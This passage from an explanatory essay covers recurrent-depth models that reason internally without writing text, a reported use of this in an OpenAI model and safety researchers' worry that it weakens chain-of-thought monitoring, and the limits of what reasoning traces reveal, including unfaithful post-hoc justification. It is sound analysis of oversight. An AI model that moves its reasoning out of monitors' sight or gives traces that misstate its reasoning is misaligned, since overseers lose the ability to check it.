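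For long runs, this means that traces from different years aren't directly comparable. If Astra can do in one forward pass what an earlier model needed two pages for, its trace for the same proof will be shorter, with bigger steps. Models now need fewer tokens for a given problem, possibly in part because they do more of the work in their layers instead of in the text, though better search and less repetition would also shorten traces.

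### Recurrent depth

A developer can also increase unwritten reasoning by changing the model's architecture. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once, while a model with recurrent depth sends it through some of the layers repeatedly before producing the next token.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe an open version in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model has three parts. An opening block P, with two layers, converts the input x into an internal representation e. A recurrent block R, with four layers, updates a working state s as many times as the user chooses. A closing block C, also with two layers, turns the last state into probabilities p for the next token:

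$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,r, \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

The starting state $s_0$ is random noise, and the recurrent block receives e again on every pass so that information about the question isn't lost. With r passes, a token goes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which is 132 layers for 32 passes and 260 for 64. The model stores weights for only eight layers.

During training, the researchers varied the number of passes at random, with an average of 32, so that the model would work with few or many. To save memory, they adjusted the weights using only the last eight passes. The finished model had 3.5 billion parameters. It stopped improving on easy questions after a few passes but kept improving on school mathematics problems with more. The user could therefore raise accuracy on these problems by running more passes, much as with a longer chain of thought, but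 the extra passes produced no text.

A working state can also carry far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a state of 5,000 16-bit numbers can hold 80,000 bits. The model may use only a small part of that capacity. Ordinary layers also pass on states of the same size, so recurrence differs only in degree from a deeper network. But a developer can add passes to a recurrent network without adding the weights that a deeper network would need.

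In September 2026, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses this technique, but only to a limited extent. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reproduces some of the reactions. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, didn't know whether Astra's reasoning was much harder to follow than that of earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now enormously increase the number of passes. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt thought the natural next step would be a model that does almost all of its reasoning internally. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that preventing a race between laboratories might require laws.

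Pachocki replied that OpenAI had worked since its first reasoning models to preserve its ability to monitor chains of thought, and that this was still a central aim of its research. He didn't say how many passes Astra makes. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's account. The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but says this wasn't a deliberate goal.

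Astra's ability to solve problems without writing has at least two possible causes, and outsiders can't tell them apart. OpenAI says that some changes in architecture have the same effect as lower perplexity, which is compatible with either cause or both. A small, fixed number of passes would let a model take more steps before it has to write something down, but there would still be a limit, so a proof of several hundred pages would probably still need a long trace. If the number of passes could grow with the difficulty of the problem, that limit would disappear.

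OpenAI hasn't said whether the model behind the unit distance proof used recurrent depth. It was an earlier model, and nobody has published a measurement of what it could do without writing out its reasoning.

### What a raw trace can establish

A raw trace reliably records what the model wrote and in what order, even if the text doesn't faithfully show the model's reasoning. With the full trace of the unit distance run, a reader could find the first mention of fields of growing degree and count the pages spent on fixed fields before it. The reader could also see how often the model tried to prove the conjecture, which lemmas it went back to check, and whether it spotted its own mistakes or carried them forward.

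A full trace shows the latest point at which an idea could have arisen, but not the earliest. If the crucial idea first appears on page 140, the model had it by then, but may have been leaning towards it for fifty pages, as happened when unmentioned hints gradually shifted a model's reasoning. Resampling from earlier points could narrow this down, but readers with only the text cannot do that.

A trace is weaker evidence about why a model made a choice. For example, the model left its choice of a tower of fields that grows by steps of 3 largely unexplained. If the raw trace contained a full page on that choice, the page might be the calculation that settled it, or a justification for a preference the model already had, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's value for the cosine. If the page contained a long calculation whose result the model couldn't have known in advance, it would be much more likely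 that the calculation settled the choice, because the model would have needed to write it out.

A trace doesn't show what a model considered and rejected without writing it down. If a trace has no failed attempts at an obvious approach, the model may never have thought of it, or may have seen at once that it wouldn't work. The traces could be identical in both cases, though a mathematician would regard the first as luck and the second as skill.
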